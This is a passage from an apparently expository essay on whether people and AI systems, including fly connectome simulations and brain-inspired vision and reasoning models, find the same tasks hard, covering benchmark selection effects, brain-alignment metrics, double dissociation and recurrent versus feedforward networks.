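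*Humanity's Sixth Sense* avoids part of this problem. Human reviewers decided which tasks to keep, and Guo and colleagues describe no step that removed tasks because models could do them. But the reviewers rejected 85% of the tasks, often because people might disagree about the answer, which partly explains why the human score was as high as 93.1%.

Keeping only what people find easy also makes it harder to detect a shared ordering, because little variation in human difficulty remains. If human and model difficulty correlate at r across all items, and selection shrinks the spread of human difficulty to a fraction u of what it was, the correlation among the remaining items is roughly

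r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.6 and u = 0.3, r′ is only 0.22. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models scored 89% on prompts that all four people solved and 93% on prompts that three of the four solved. This is weak evidence against a shared ordering of difficulty, because *Humanity's First Exam* had already excluded every prompt that people found harder.

### What a fair sample would look like

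To compare fairly how tasks rank in difficulty for people and for AI systems, researchers would have to choose the tasks before seeing any scores. For example, they could record what a random sample of people do at work and at home for a week, and draw task families at random from that list. The list would include some tasks that are easy for both people and AI, and some that are hard for both. The researchers would then write easy and hard items for every family, and remove an item only if it was ambiguous, not because of whether people or models got it right.

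People and models would also need the same information and tools. In *Humanity's First Exam*, neither could use a calculator. In the study of eight patterns, people looked at icons while the models read words, so the difference in format might explain part of any disagreement.

The sample would need many task families. A correlation of 0.5 between people and a model would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to 0.9 if measured across six families, and about 0.3 to 0.7 across sixty. *LEVANTE-bench* comes closest to a fair sample among these studies, because its tests already existed and researchers usually give all of them to the same children. But it has only six tasks, selected partly because vision-language models could take them.

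The list would still be one of many possible lists, but a result for one clearly described population of tasks would be more useful than a collection of surprising failures.

### Whether the gap is closing

AI scores on these tests are rising quickly. When *OSWorld 2.0* came out in June 2026, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 54.8%. Steel.dev's leaderboard now lists Claude Fable 5.1 with 41.7% fully completed and an average partial score of 77.9%, but these figures are not directly comparable because Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for that run. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 46.6%.

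The size of the gap between people and AI systems can depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that people can work out without instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on it, but Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that the model got this score with OpenAI's own set-up and scored 62.7% with the standard one.

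Higher scores do not by themselves make an AI's difficulty ordering more human, because a model could improve equally at everything. The results of *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that the ordering is changing too. These are the shares of prompt groups that successive models would answer correctly 16 times in a row:

| Model | Mathematics and rule-following | Reasoning and language | Spatial | Vision |
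|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 81.5% | 33.4% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 88.9% | 84.0% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |

The gap between mathematics and vision shrank from 40 points in Claude Fable 5.1 to 21 in Claude Fable 5.2, and from 19 in GPT-6 Astra to 8 in GPT-6.2 Astra. Vision is no longer the weakest category for GPT-6.2 Astra, although its scores in the last three columns are too close to rank confidently. Mathematics is still its strongest category and was people's weakest, so part of the reversal remains.

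Once failures on these prompts are too rare to rank the categories, researchers could make the tasks harder in the same steps for people and models, for example by adding mugs to the pictures and digits to the sums. They could then see which category people start to fail first and whether models start to fail the same one first.

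## Whether systems modelled on the brain inherit its ordering

So far, the tests have compared people with AI systems whose structure is based only loosely on the brain. There is no human emulation to test, so the nearest evidence comes from systems that copy part of a brain, such as its wiring or activity. The most complete of these copy the brains of fruit flies.

### Fly brains in late 2026

A wiring map, or connectome, shows which neurons in a nervous system connect and through how many synapses. In September 2026, Google, the research centre HHMI Janelia and their collaborators published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. According to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, the map includes all 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons,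 roughly 500,000 times as many.

Maps of mammal brains are far less complete. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, put the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain at one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is 0.00007% of a human brain. Even in tiny animals, the best recordings of brain activity cover only about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and about half of a roundworm's neurons.

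A map is also not a working model, because it leaves out the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). After the September release, people posted videos of simulated fly brains playing video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code was available and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most did not run all the way from sensation to movement, and the one that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had overlearned a single track and made little use of its visual input.

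To find out how much the wiring can do by itself, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned the map of a female fly into a network of 172,433 simulated cells, about 6,400 of which carry non-neuronal labels. Every cell follows the same rule:

τ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

Here v is the cell's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage (−52 millivolts), g is the input from other cells, and τ is 20 milliseconds. A cell fires when v rises above −45 millivolts. Each incoming signal raises g by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the sender is excitatory and lowers it by the same amount if the sender is inhibitory. The effect fades within milliseconds. About 160 excitatory synapses have to act at the same time to make a resting cell fire. The researchers took all the values from an earlier model and did no training.

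They then stimulated 15 pathways whose role in the animal is known. Seven behaved as biologists would expect. For example, sugar sensors activated the neuron that extends the mouthparts, and bitter sensors suppressed this response. Some of the failures reflected gaps in the map. The neuron that triggers an escape jump did not activate the jumping muscle's neuron, because in a real fly the two also have an electrical connection, which the map doesn't record. When the researchers added this connection by hand, the pathway worked.

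The network also controlled a simulated body, which walked around walls to reach 95% of 32 odour sources. With a rewired network, which kept each cell's number of connections but shuffled its partners, the fly reached only 18%. However, two hand-written rules linked the network to the body. One rule set the direction of each turn from the difference in odour between left and right, while the network supplied only how strongly the fly should approach or avoid the smell. The 95% is therefore partly due to the rules.

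### A difficulty ordering in a fly model

The model's sense of smell provides rare evidence about which tasks are harder than others for a copy of a brain. In a real fly, 5 to 10% of the cells in the brain's odour-learning centre respond to a given smell. In the model, 68% responded to either of two test smells, and the most active cells were nearly the same for both. When Minnick and colleagues trained the model to avoid one smell, its response to the other fell by about as much as its response to the first, however little the two smells had in common.

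The researchers then reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength and trained the model again. The effect on an untrained smell now depended on how many of the trained smell's five input channels it shared:

| Channels shared | Effect on the untrained smell, as a share of the effect on the trained one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 4 | 96% |

Real flies also generalise more between smells that activate similar sets of cells, so they should find it harder to learn to avoid one such smell but not the other. The model with untuned synapses lost this ordering even though it had the fly's wiring, and changing one class of synapse largely restored it. An emulation with the right connections but the wrong synaptic strengths could likewise fail to inherit the order of difficulty within a single task family. In their report, Zanichelli and colleagues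 describe which biological details a faithful emulation needs as an unresolved question.

Models can also behave like an animal for reasons that have little to do with its wiring. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, simulated the leg circuits of two male flies and compared them with rewired versions. Many rewired networks produced a stronger walking rhythm than the real wiring did. The real wiring did better at making opposing muscles take turns, which the researchers scored as

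S = average of −ρ(extensor, flexor)

where ρ is the correlation over time between the signals to the muscles that straighten a joint and those that bend it. Pairs in which either signal barely varied counted as zero. A high S means that one muscle group is active while the other rests. The real wiring scored 0.31 in one fly and 0.17 in the other, while no rewired network exceeded 0.15 and 0.08 respectively.

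Training makes it even harder to tell how much the wiring contributes. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller that uses the fly's own wiring to move a simulated fly body. Good walking alone would not show that this wiring was responsible. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which the wiring of a roundworm, an animal with no legs, also made a simulated fly walk realistically through a trained interface.

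None of these fly models can show which human capabilities an emulation would find hard, because neither a fly nor a copy of its brain can multiply or name a cat. The results might not carry over to mammals either. Mineault points out that wiring largely determines function in flies, whose brains are all very similar, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. If so, a human wiring map without accurate synapse strengths would probably leave out more of what affects how hard a task is than a fly map does.

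### How researchers score a match with the brain

Vision allows a test on something that people can do, because researchers can measure how closely an image network's internal activity resembles a brain's. The most common method is linear prediction. Researchers show the same pictures to a person or monkey and to the network, and record how each neuron or small patch of the brain responds. They then look for a weighted sum of the network's internal activities that predicts the response:

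predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x is the activity of one unit in the network and each w is a weight. They choose the weights using some of the pictures and test them on the rest. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the measured responses to the new pictures.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied this method on a larger scale in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*. They used the internal activity of AI models that process video, sound and text together to predict the activity of 1,000 patches of cortex in four people watching the sitcom *Friends*.

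Another method compares patterns of similarity, as *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) explains. Researchers measure how differently the brain responds to each pair of pictures, do the same for the network, and correlate the two sets of differences. An invented example with three pictures:

| Pair | Difference in the brain | Difference in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.3 |
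| Cat and truck | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Dog and truck | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The brain and the network both respond most similarly to the cat and the dog, but they differ in which animal's response is less like the response to the truck. The rank correlation is 0.5.

Brain-Score, a widely used set of tests, combines several such comparisons. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) lists its main parts as predictions of neural activity in four areas of the primate visual system (V1, V2, V4 and IT) and comparisons with people's behaviour when they recognise objects. V1 is the first area of cortex to process an image, and IT is a later area that responds to whole objects.

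Linear prediction of brain activity is now too easy a test to separate the best models. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that very different vision models had similar scores, and that the best of them predicted people's brain activity at least as well as other people's brain activity did. By this measure, a network can be as close to a human brain as another human brain is, but that doesn't show that it finds the same pictures hard.

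A network that predicts brain activity well will not necessarily make the same errors as the brain, because linear prediction tests which information a network contains, while its errors depend on which information it uses. Two networks could both detect the shapes and surface textures of objects, but one might identify objects by shape and the other by texture. If they contain the same features, they will predict brain activity equally well. But given a black silhouette of a cat, the first will probably be right, while the second will have no texture to use. Zhang and colleagues similarly caution that a high prediction score does not establish that a model has the brain's structure or mechanisms.

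### Brain match and human-like errors

Early comparisons suggested that people and image networks find similar things hard. In 2016, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues published one such comparison, *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree...* They briefly showed 89 people pictures of cars, ships, motorcycles and animals, and gave the same pictures to two convolutional networks. These networks borrow from the visual cortex in that each early unit responds to a small patch of the picture and later layers combine the results. For both people and networks, turning an object in depth caused the most trouble, followed by changing its size, rotating it within the picture, and moving it.

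Two random rankings of four items would match only one time in 24, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. It may still have little to do with the brain. Turning a car in depth hides some of its parts and reveals others, while moving it across the picture leaves every part visible. Turning might therefore be harder to handle for any system that recognises objects from their appearance.

More accurate networks seemed to match brains better, and some recent work still finds this. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between vision models' accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and their match with brain activity. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023), by Linsley, Serre and colleagues, reports the opposite. As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, they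 became worse at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, apparently because they relied on different parts of the pictures. The two studies used different models and recordings, so both results may be correct.

Linsley and colleagues avoided the trade-off by training networks to rely on the parts of each picture that people find informative. These networks were both accurate and better at predicting IT neurons. A network can therefore be highly accurate without becoming less like the brain, though training for accuracy alone doesn't reliably increase the resemblance.

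*How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) compared brain-match scores with behavioural scores for models on Brain-Score. The correlations between the two were low and sometimes negative, so a model's brain match is a poor guide to how human-like its mistakes are. Behavioural measures tended to agree with each other, although one agreed better with scores for V1 than with other behavioural measures.

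An experiment that directly changed how closely networks matched the brain had a more positive result. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) trained image networks to imitate recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaque monkeys while keeping their accuracy on object recognition. The more closely a network came to match IT, the more its errors resembled people's, but this improvement did not extend to kinds of object missing from the recordings. The experiment is better evidence than a correlation across existing models, which differ in many other ways. It suggests that a network trained to imitate the brain's activity can also inherit some of its difficulty ordering, at least for the kinds of object in the recordings.

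### Errors on silhouettes and distorted pictures

Two studies from 2026 examined how closely the errors of current image models resemble people's, but neither measured how well the models match the brain. Athreya and Malladi gave 45 models the silhouettes that ten people had tried to identify. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those made errors that matched people's as closely as two people's errors typically match each other. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and how closely its errors matched people's was 0.38.

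All four were commercial models, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Opus's success or failure on each silhouette correlated at 0.81 with the share of people who identified it correctly. For SigLIP, another model that beat people on accuracy, the correlation was 0.53. Anthropic did not build Opus to resemble a brain, so brain-like structure isn't necessary for a human-like ordering on this task. But this is only one task with 80 pictures, and the models that were most human-like on one of the study's other tasks were often unremarkable on another.

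Training made a large difference even between networks with very similar structures. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, came close to the human level of agreement. BEiT and MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures, had the lowest agreement. Captions might help because people wrote them, but they can't be the whole explanation. SigLIP also learned from captions and shared little of the human error pattern.

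Distorted pictures provide a more direct comparison of structures. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and let each patch influence all the others from the start. Convolutional networks are the more brain-inspired of the two. The researchers graded each type of blur, noise or other distortion by how much it affected people:

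Δ = (mean score on distorted pictures − mean score on normal pictures) / spread of scores on normal pictures

The scores are people's accuracies p, converted to log(p/(1 − p)) so that differences near 100% still count, and the spread is their standard deviation. For example, if accuracy falls from 95% to 80% and the spread is 0.5, Δ is about −3.1. Δ puts different distortions on one scale, so a blurred picture and a noisy one can count as equally hard for people. Xu and colleagues left out distortions so severe that people were only guessing.

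The convolutional networks' errors were more like people's than the transformers' were under mild distortions, but less like people's under severe ones, when their error consistency with people fell almost to zero for blurred and noisy pictures. The more brain-inspired design therefore had an advantage only on pictures that people found fairly easy. Models trained on both pictures and text were the most consistently human-like. Xu and colleagues add that the differences between families of models might come from training as well as structure.

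No model in Xu and colleagues' study came close to the level of agreement between people, whereas four did in Athreya and Malladi's. The two studies used different pictures, and Xu and colleagues tested mostly older, smaller models, so the results don't contradict each other.

### Structure, activity and behaviour

A system can resemble a person in its structure, its internal activity or its behaviour, and the cases above show that it can resemble a person in one of these ways without the others.

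| System | Structure | Internal activity | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful human emulation (none exists) | Human | Human | Human |
| Untrained fly model | The fly's wiring, with simplified neurons | Partly like a fly's | Some fly behaviour, with help from hand-written rules |
| Worm wiring in a fly's body | A worm's | Not compared with a fly's | Walks like a fly after training |
| Image network with a high brain match | Mostly unlike a brain | Predicts brain activity well | Errors may or may not be human-like |
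| Centaur | An ordinary language model's | Somewhat more brain-like after training | Predicts many human choices |

Researchers sometimes borrow structure from the brain only to improve performance. Zhang and colleagues added seven small modules to existing AI models, one for each of seven large networks in the human cortex, and trained each module on questions that matched its network. Accuracy rose in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. In 14 of them, it rose more than it did with the same number of modules started from random settings, and the average advantage across all 15 was 3.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues measured how many questions the models got right, not whether the remaining errors fell on questions that people also find hard.

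Centaur is a language model that copies human behaviour without copying the brain's structure. Binz and colleagues introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an ordinary language model, on over 10 million choices that more than 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur then predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did, and its predictions also held up when the researchers changed an experiment's story or structure. Its internal activity also came to match human brain scans more closely, although it was not trained on any scans.

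Critics doubt that Centaur works like a human mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers reported that it could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people usually manage about seven. For a person, a list of 20 digits is much harder than a list of five because it exceeds what short-term memory can hold. Centaur has the whole list in its input, so it doesn't face this limit. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced an experiment's instructions with an order always to give one particular answer, and found that Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. It seems to have relied partly on statistical patterns in the answers, which it could do without understanding the task.

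Centaur is a simulation rather than an emulation, like a language model trained on someone's diary. It can probably reproduce the human order of difficulty in experiments like those it learned from, since a model that predicts people's choices must also predict many of their mistakes. The digit test suggests that Centaur can depart from that order when the difficulty comes from a human limit it doesn't share.

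A partial copy of a brain may therefore inherit some of the brain's difficulty ordering, but only where it reproduces whatever causes the difficulty. For the fly model, the cause was the strength of certain synapses, and for digit lists it would be the small capacity of human short-term memory. The vision experiments all rank pictures or distortions within one task, recognising objects, so they can't show whether a system modelled on the brain would, like a person, find multiplication harder than recognising a cat.

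## What a disagreement can reveal about design

Centaur can recall much longer lists of digits than people can, probably because of a difference in design. It is tempting to reason this way about any reversal in difficulty. As an argument, it runs:

1. System X finds task A easier than task B.
2. System Y finds B easier than A.
3. X and Y therefore differ in some principle of their design.

The conclusion can be false even if the premises are true. Someone who grew up in Paris finds a French crossword easier than an English one, and someone who grew up in London finds the reverse. Their brains have the same design, but their experiences differ.

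### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, use a similar argument. Some patients cannot recognise faces but can still recognise most objects, and a few have the opposite problem. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and they usually conclude from it that the brain handles faces and objects with partly separate mechanisms. The first kind of patient would not be enough to show this, because faces all look alike and so might just be harder to recognise, and damage might affect the harder task first.

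In this invented example, each patient is better than the other at one task:

| | Faces recognised | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 40% | 90% |
| Patient 2 | 90% | 40% |

If success at both tasks rose with a single general ability, the patient with more of it would do better at both. Neither patient in the table did, so success at both tasks can't depend on a single ability in this way.

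A reversed difficulty ordering doesn't by itself show that two solvers differ in design. In the earlier example of a riddle and a calculation, the solvers disagreed about which was harder, but the stronger solver was better at both, so one ability could explain the results. Before inferring anything about design, a researcher should check that each solver beats the other at one of the tasks. People and many language models pass this check, since people do better on abstract visual puzzles and the models do better on graduate-level science questions.

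Passing the test shows that the systems differ in more than one way, but it doesn't show that any of those differences is in their design. The crossword solvers would pass too. Neuropsychologists can conclude more because their patients had much the same kind of brain before the damage. A person and a language model never shared a design, and they differ in structure, training, senses, memory and much else.

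The argument therefore needs three further assumptions when applied to people and machines: both systems have had comparable experience of A and B, the test set them the same problem, and their failures reflect what they are unable to do rather than how they were tested. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who makes the last point by distinguishing performance (the score) from competence (the underlying ability).

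### Ruling out other explanations

Each of these assumptions can fail in familiar ways:

| Other explanation | How it could produce a reversal | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A model has seen A far more often than B, as with the cipher shifts in *Embers of autoregression* | Train the same design on data in which A and B are equally common |
| Input format | People see B as a picture, and a model has to read it as text | Give the same system both formats |
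| Time allowed | People glimpse each item, and a model can take as long as it likes | Vary the time or the number of steps for both |
| Practice | People have done A for years and have never tried B | Let both systems practise until neither improves |
| Choice of items | The test's authors kept hard examples of A and easy examples of B | Choose the items before seeing any scores |

Several of these may apply at once. For instance, the reversal between arithmetic and mazes could come from the models' training data, from the models having to read the mazes as images, or from both.

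Wrong answer keys can also produce a reversal. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to answer questions from nine AI benchmarks, most of them about social or moral judgement. On average, people's answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time. On a task about whether a remark was supportive, the figure was 45%, slightly below chance. A model of any design that had learned the official answers would seem to find this task much easier than people do.

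The best way to rule out all of these at once is to change one feature of a design and leave everything else alone. Suppose an image network without feedback connections recognises 90% of objects in plain view and 50% of half-hidden ones. An otherwise identical network with feedback recognises 92% and 77%. Feedback has then reduced the gap between the two tasks by

(90 − 50) − (92 − 77) = 25 percentage points.

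The networks had the same training and saw the same pictures, so neither the training nor the pictures can explain the 25-point difference. But adding feedback also gives a network more steps of computation and usually more adjustable connections, either of which might help by itself.

An emulation would be ideal for such experiments. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* recommends studying how networks and brains differ instead of how they resemble each other, and describes "replica" models that copy a brain in full detail. A researcher could switch off the dopamine system in one copy of a replica and see which abilities suffered compared with an intact copy that had the same memories. No such emulation exists, so researchers have had to use animals and much simpler networks.

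### Pictures that monkeys recognise and a network misses

Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) made a careful attempt to trace a disagreement to a design feature. They tested whether the brain needs recurrent connections, which carry signals backwards or sideways, to recognise objects at a glance. The visual cortex has many of these connections, whereas in a feedforward network signals pass through each layer once, from the picture to the answer.

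Researchers showed 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and chairs, to 88 people and two monkeys. Each picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and the viewer then chose between two objects. They gave the same choices to AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward network.

The researchers measured performance by d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as a viewer gets better at telling two objects apart. For a viewer who doesn't favour either answer, 60% accuracy is a d′ of 0.5 and 84% is a d′ of 2. They found 266 "challenge" pictures, on which the monkeys' d′ was at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet's, and 149 "control" pictures, on which the two differed by no more than 0.4.

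This gap proves little by itself, because the researchers chose the challenge pictures because AlexNet failed on them. But if monkeys use recurrent connections to recognise these pictures, their brains should also take longer to do it, which the selection did not guarantee. The researchers recorded from 424 sites in IT, the late visual area that responds to whole objects. For every 10-millisecond window, they trained a simple classifier to identify the object from the activity at these sites. They noted when the classifier became as accurate as the monkeys.

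The median was 115 milliseconds after the picture appeared for control pictures and 145 milliseconds for challenge pictures. Signals take about 10 to 15 milliseconds to pass from one visual area to the next, so the extra 30 milliseconds would allow at least two more stages of processing.

Kar and colleagues tested several other explanations for the delay:

- The challenge pictures might have taken longer to reach IT. But activity there began at almost exactly the same time for both sets, with a difference of 0.17 milliseconds.
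- They might have had lower contrast or some other simple visual defect. When the researchers equalised such properties, a delay of about 24 milliseconds remained.
- The monkeys might have been thinking about the task. The delay was about 28 milliseconds when they only watched the pictures, and a similar delay appeared in monkeys that had never learned the task.

AlexNet also resembled early activity in IT more than late activity. It predicted 44% of the explainable variation in the responses at around 100 milliseconds, but less than 20% later, when the answers to many challenge pictures emerged.

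In a further experiment, a scrambled image replaced each picture almost immediately, which is thought to disrupt recurrent processing. This harmed the monkeys' performance more on challenge pictures than on control pictures. The difference disappeared when the monkeys had 267 milliseconds to look at the picture first.

Two years later, Kar and DiCarlo (2021), in *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, came closer to changing a single feature. They used a drug to silence parts of the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that sends signals back to the visual system. The monkeys got worse at the pictures that IT solves late, and their behaviour and IT activity became more like a feedforward network's. This is much stronger evidence than timing, although silencing an area stops everything it does, not only its feedback to the visual system.

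### Feedback or more steps

The timing evidence has become harder to interpret. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (2024) points out that a feedforward system could also be slow on hard pictures if activity takes time to build up at each stage. Equal starting times in IT don't rule this out, because activity can start on time and still build up slowly.

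In *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) recorded from IT and from V4, which feeds into IT, while two monkeys looked at 1,000 photographs. Activity in V4 at 46 milliseconds helped predict activity in IT at 74 milliseconds, and activity in V4 at 80 milliseconds helped predict activity in IT at 120 milliseconds. The earlier signal was mostly about simple visual features, and the later one was more about the kind of object. Late information in IT may therefore arrive from V4 in a second wave, so its lateness doesn't show that it came back from a higher area. Anthes and colleagues still think recurrent connections probably drive these changes.

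A larger problem is that a feedforward network can do what a recurrent one does if it has enough layers. Suppose a recurrent layer receives a picture x and updates its activity h by the rule

h(t) = f(Ux + Wh(t − 1))

where U and W are connection strengths. Running this for three steps gives the same result as passing the picture through three layers that all use the same U and W. If AlexNet fails where a monkey succeeds, the reason could be that it has too few steps, however it arranges them.

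Kar and colleagues found signs of this themselves. Feedforward networks with more than 20 layers failed on fewer pictures than AlexNet and better predicted late activity in IT. The pictures these networks still failed on took monkeys' brains even longer to recognize.

Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, tested whether recurrent networks have a more human-like order of difficulty than feedforward ones. They made pictures harder to recognise in 16 ways, such as covering 40% or 80% of an object with black blobs. They showed the altered and unaltered pictures to 218 people (after exclusions) and to 15 networks, some recurrent and some feedforward. They then correlated each network's accuracy across the 17 conditions with people's.

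Every network agreed fairly well with people, with correlations above 0.65. VGG16, a large feedforward network, had the highest, at 0.85. Recurrent networks agreed with people more than the small feedforward networks they were built from. But when the researchers enlarged the feedforward networks to a similar size, these agreed with people more than all the recurrent networks of the same family. The recurrent networks' advantage over the small networks was therefore probably due to size, and without the enlarged networks the researchers would have attributed it to feedback.

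This shows that a human-like ordering on this task is poor evidence of feedback. Feedback could still be important in the brain, since these networks have only a rough version of it.

Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, separated the effect of a network's size from the effect of how many steps it computes. They trained 23 designs to name two items of clothing in a picture when one covered 50% to 75% of the other. Recurrent networks did better with five steps than with two, although they had the same number of adjustable connections. A feedforward network with 12 convolutional layers did nearly as well as the best recurrent network. Across the designs, the number of successive computations predicted accuracy better than the number of connections did.

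However, the recurrent networks reached their answers differently, by using what they had recognised about the item in front to make sense of the gaps in the item behind. Kang and colleagues call this "explaining away". For example, if a bag hides a shirt's sleeve, a network that has identified the bag need not treat the missing sleeve as a feature of the shirt. The feedforward networks did not do this, even when they were just as accurate. An experiment found signs that people also use explaining away.

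The original disagreement between monkeys and AlexNet therefore did reveal something about design, namely that brains process some pictures in more successive steps than AlexNet can. AlexNet's errors could not show that brains do this through feedback, and the best evidence for that came from silencing part of a brain.

### A brain-inspired model that did well for other reasons

People credited the wrong part of the design of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). Sapient, an AI laboratory in Singapore, published the model in June 2025 and said it was inspired by how the brain processes information at several speeds. HRM has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. Although it has only 27 million parameters, far fewer than a language model has, Sapient reported that it solved 41% of ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles designed to be hard for neural networks.

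HRM, a small brain-inspired model, does well on puzzles but can't hold a conversation, so its difficulty ordering seems very different from a language model's. It solved 32% of a set of hidden puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark, which ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, considered impressive for its size. ARC Prize's analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, changed one part of the system at a time and found that HRM's two-speed structure contributed little to the score.

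| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 percentage points at most |
| Let the model revise its answer once during training instead of never | Rises by 13 points |
| Allow up to eight rounds instead of one | Doubles |
| Train on the 400 test puzzles' examples only, leaving out 560 other puzzles | Falls from 41% to 31% |

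Even the 5 points may not be due to the structure, because HRM did more computation than the transformer that replaced it.

Most of the gain came from a loop that feeds the model's answer back in so the model can improve it. A defender of HRM could call this loop brain-inspired too, since it is a kind of feedback. But the Universal Transformer, an earlier design, already had a similar loop, and the loop works with an ordinary transformer inside.

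Practice explains much of the rest. Each ARC puzzle comes with a few solved examples, and HRM had trained on many rotated, flipped and recoloured versions of the examples for the test puzzles themselves, though it had not seen the answers it would have to give. It identifies each puzzle by a code number and can't attempt one whose number was missing from its training. A person taking the same test sees each puzzle's examples for the first time. HRM's relative strength at ARC is therefore better evidence of how Sapient trained it than of how closely it resembles a brain.

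The Tiny Recursive Model, a later model built on HRM, also repeatedly improves its own answer. ARC Prize reports that it solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million parameters. Again, it was unclear how much of this came from the architecture, from extra computation during the test, or from knowledge specific to the puzzles, as *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) notes.

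### Choosing items that divide two models

When researchers can't alter a system, as with a living person, they can still choose more informative test items. Two good image networks will give the same answer to most ordinary photographs, so a person's answers to those photographs can't show which network is more human-like. If the networks agree on 95% of photographs, only 50 in a test of 1,000 could distinguish them.

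Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, propose making pictures on which the networks disagree. A program starts with a picture and keeps adjusting it until one network is confident that it shows, say, a 3 and the other is confident that it shows a 7. One simple way to score a picture would be

controversy = the smaller of p₁(3) and p₂(7)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to those answers. If they are 0.95 and 0.90, the score is 0.90. If they are 0.95 and 0.20, it is only 0.20, because the second network isn't confident that the picture shows a 7. The researchers then ask people what they see. Whatever people answer must count against at least one network, since they can't agree with both.

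Adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to fool a network, are less useful than controversial pictures for telling networks apart. The same adversarial example may fool both networks, and then it doesn't distinguish them. Making one also requires knowing the right answer, whereas a controversial picture only has to make the networks disagree.

The same idea could apply to difficulty. Suppose one theory is that people find a picture harder when more of the object is hidden, and another is that they find it harder when the background is more cluttered. A slightly hidden object on a cluttered background and a mostly hidden one on a plain background would be a good pair to test, because the theories make opposite predictions about which is harder. Such a test can show which theory is better, but not how often people and networks disagree in general, because the researchers chose the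 items to produce disagreement.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Without such items, even a very large dataset may not identify a design. Avitan and Golan (2025) showed this in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, using 20 image networks and about 4.5 million human choices from a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out.

A network can do this task if it has a measure of how similar any two pictures are. If S(b, c) is the similarity between pictures b and c, the probability that it picks a as the odd one out is

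p(a) = exp(S(b, c)) / [exp(S(a, b)) + exp(S(a, c)) + exp(S(b, c))]

leaving out a factor that controls how random the choices are. Suppose a is a cat, b a car and c a truck, with similarities of 2 for the car and the truck, 1 for the cat and the car, and 0 for the cat and the truck. The network then picks the cat 67% of the time.

Before comparing a network with people, researchers usually adjust its features by finding the weighted combinations that best predict human choices. Avitan and Golan did this for all 20 networks. They then used one network to generate artificial choices, as noisy as real people's, and refitted all 20 networks to those choices, including the one that had generated them. If the method works, that network should fit the artificial choices best.

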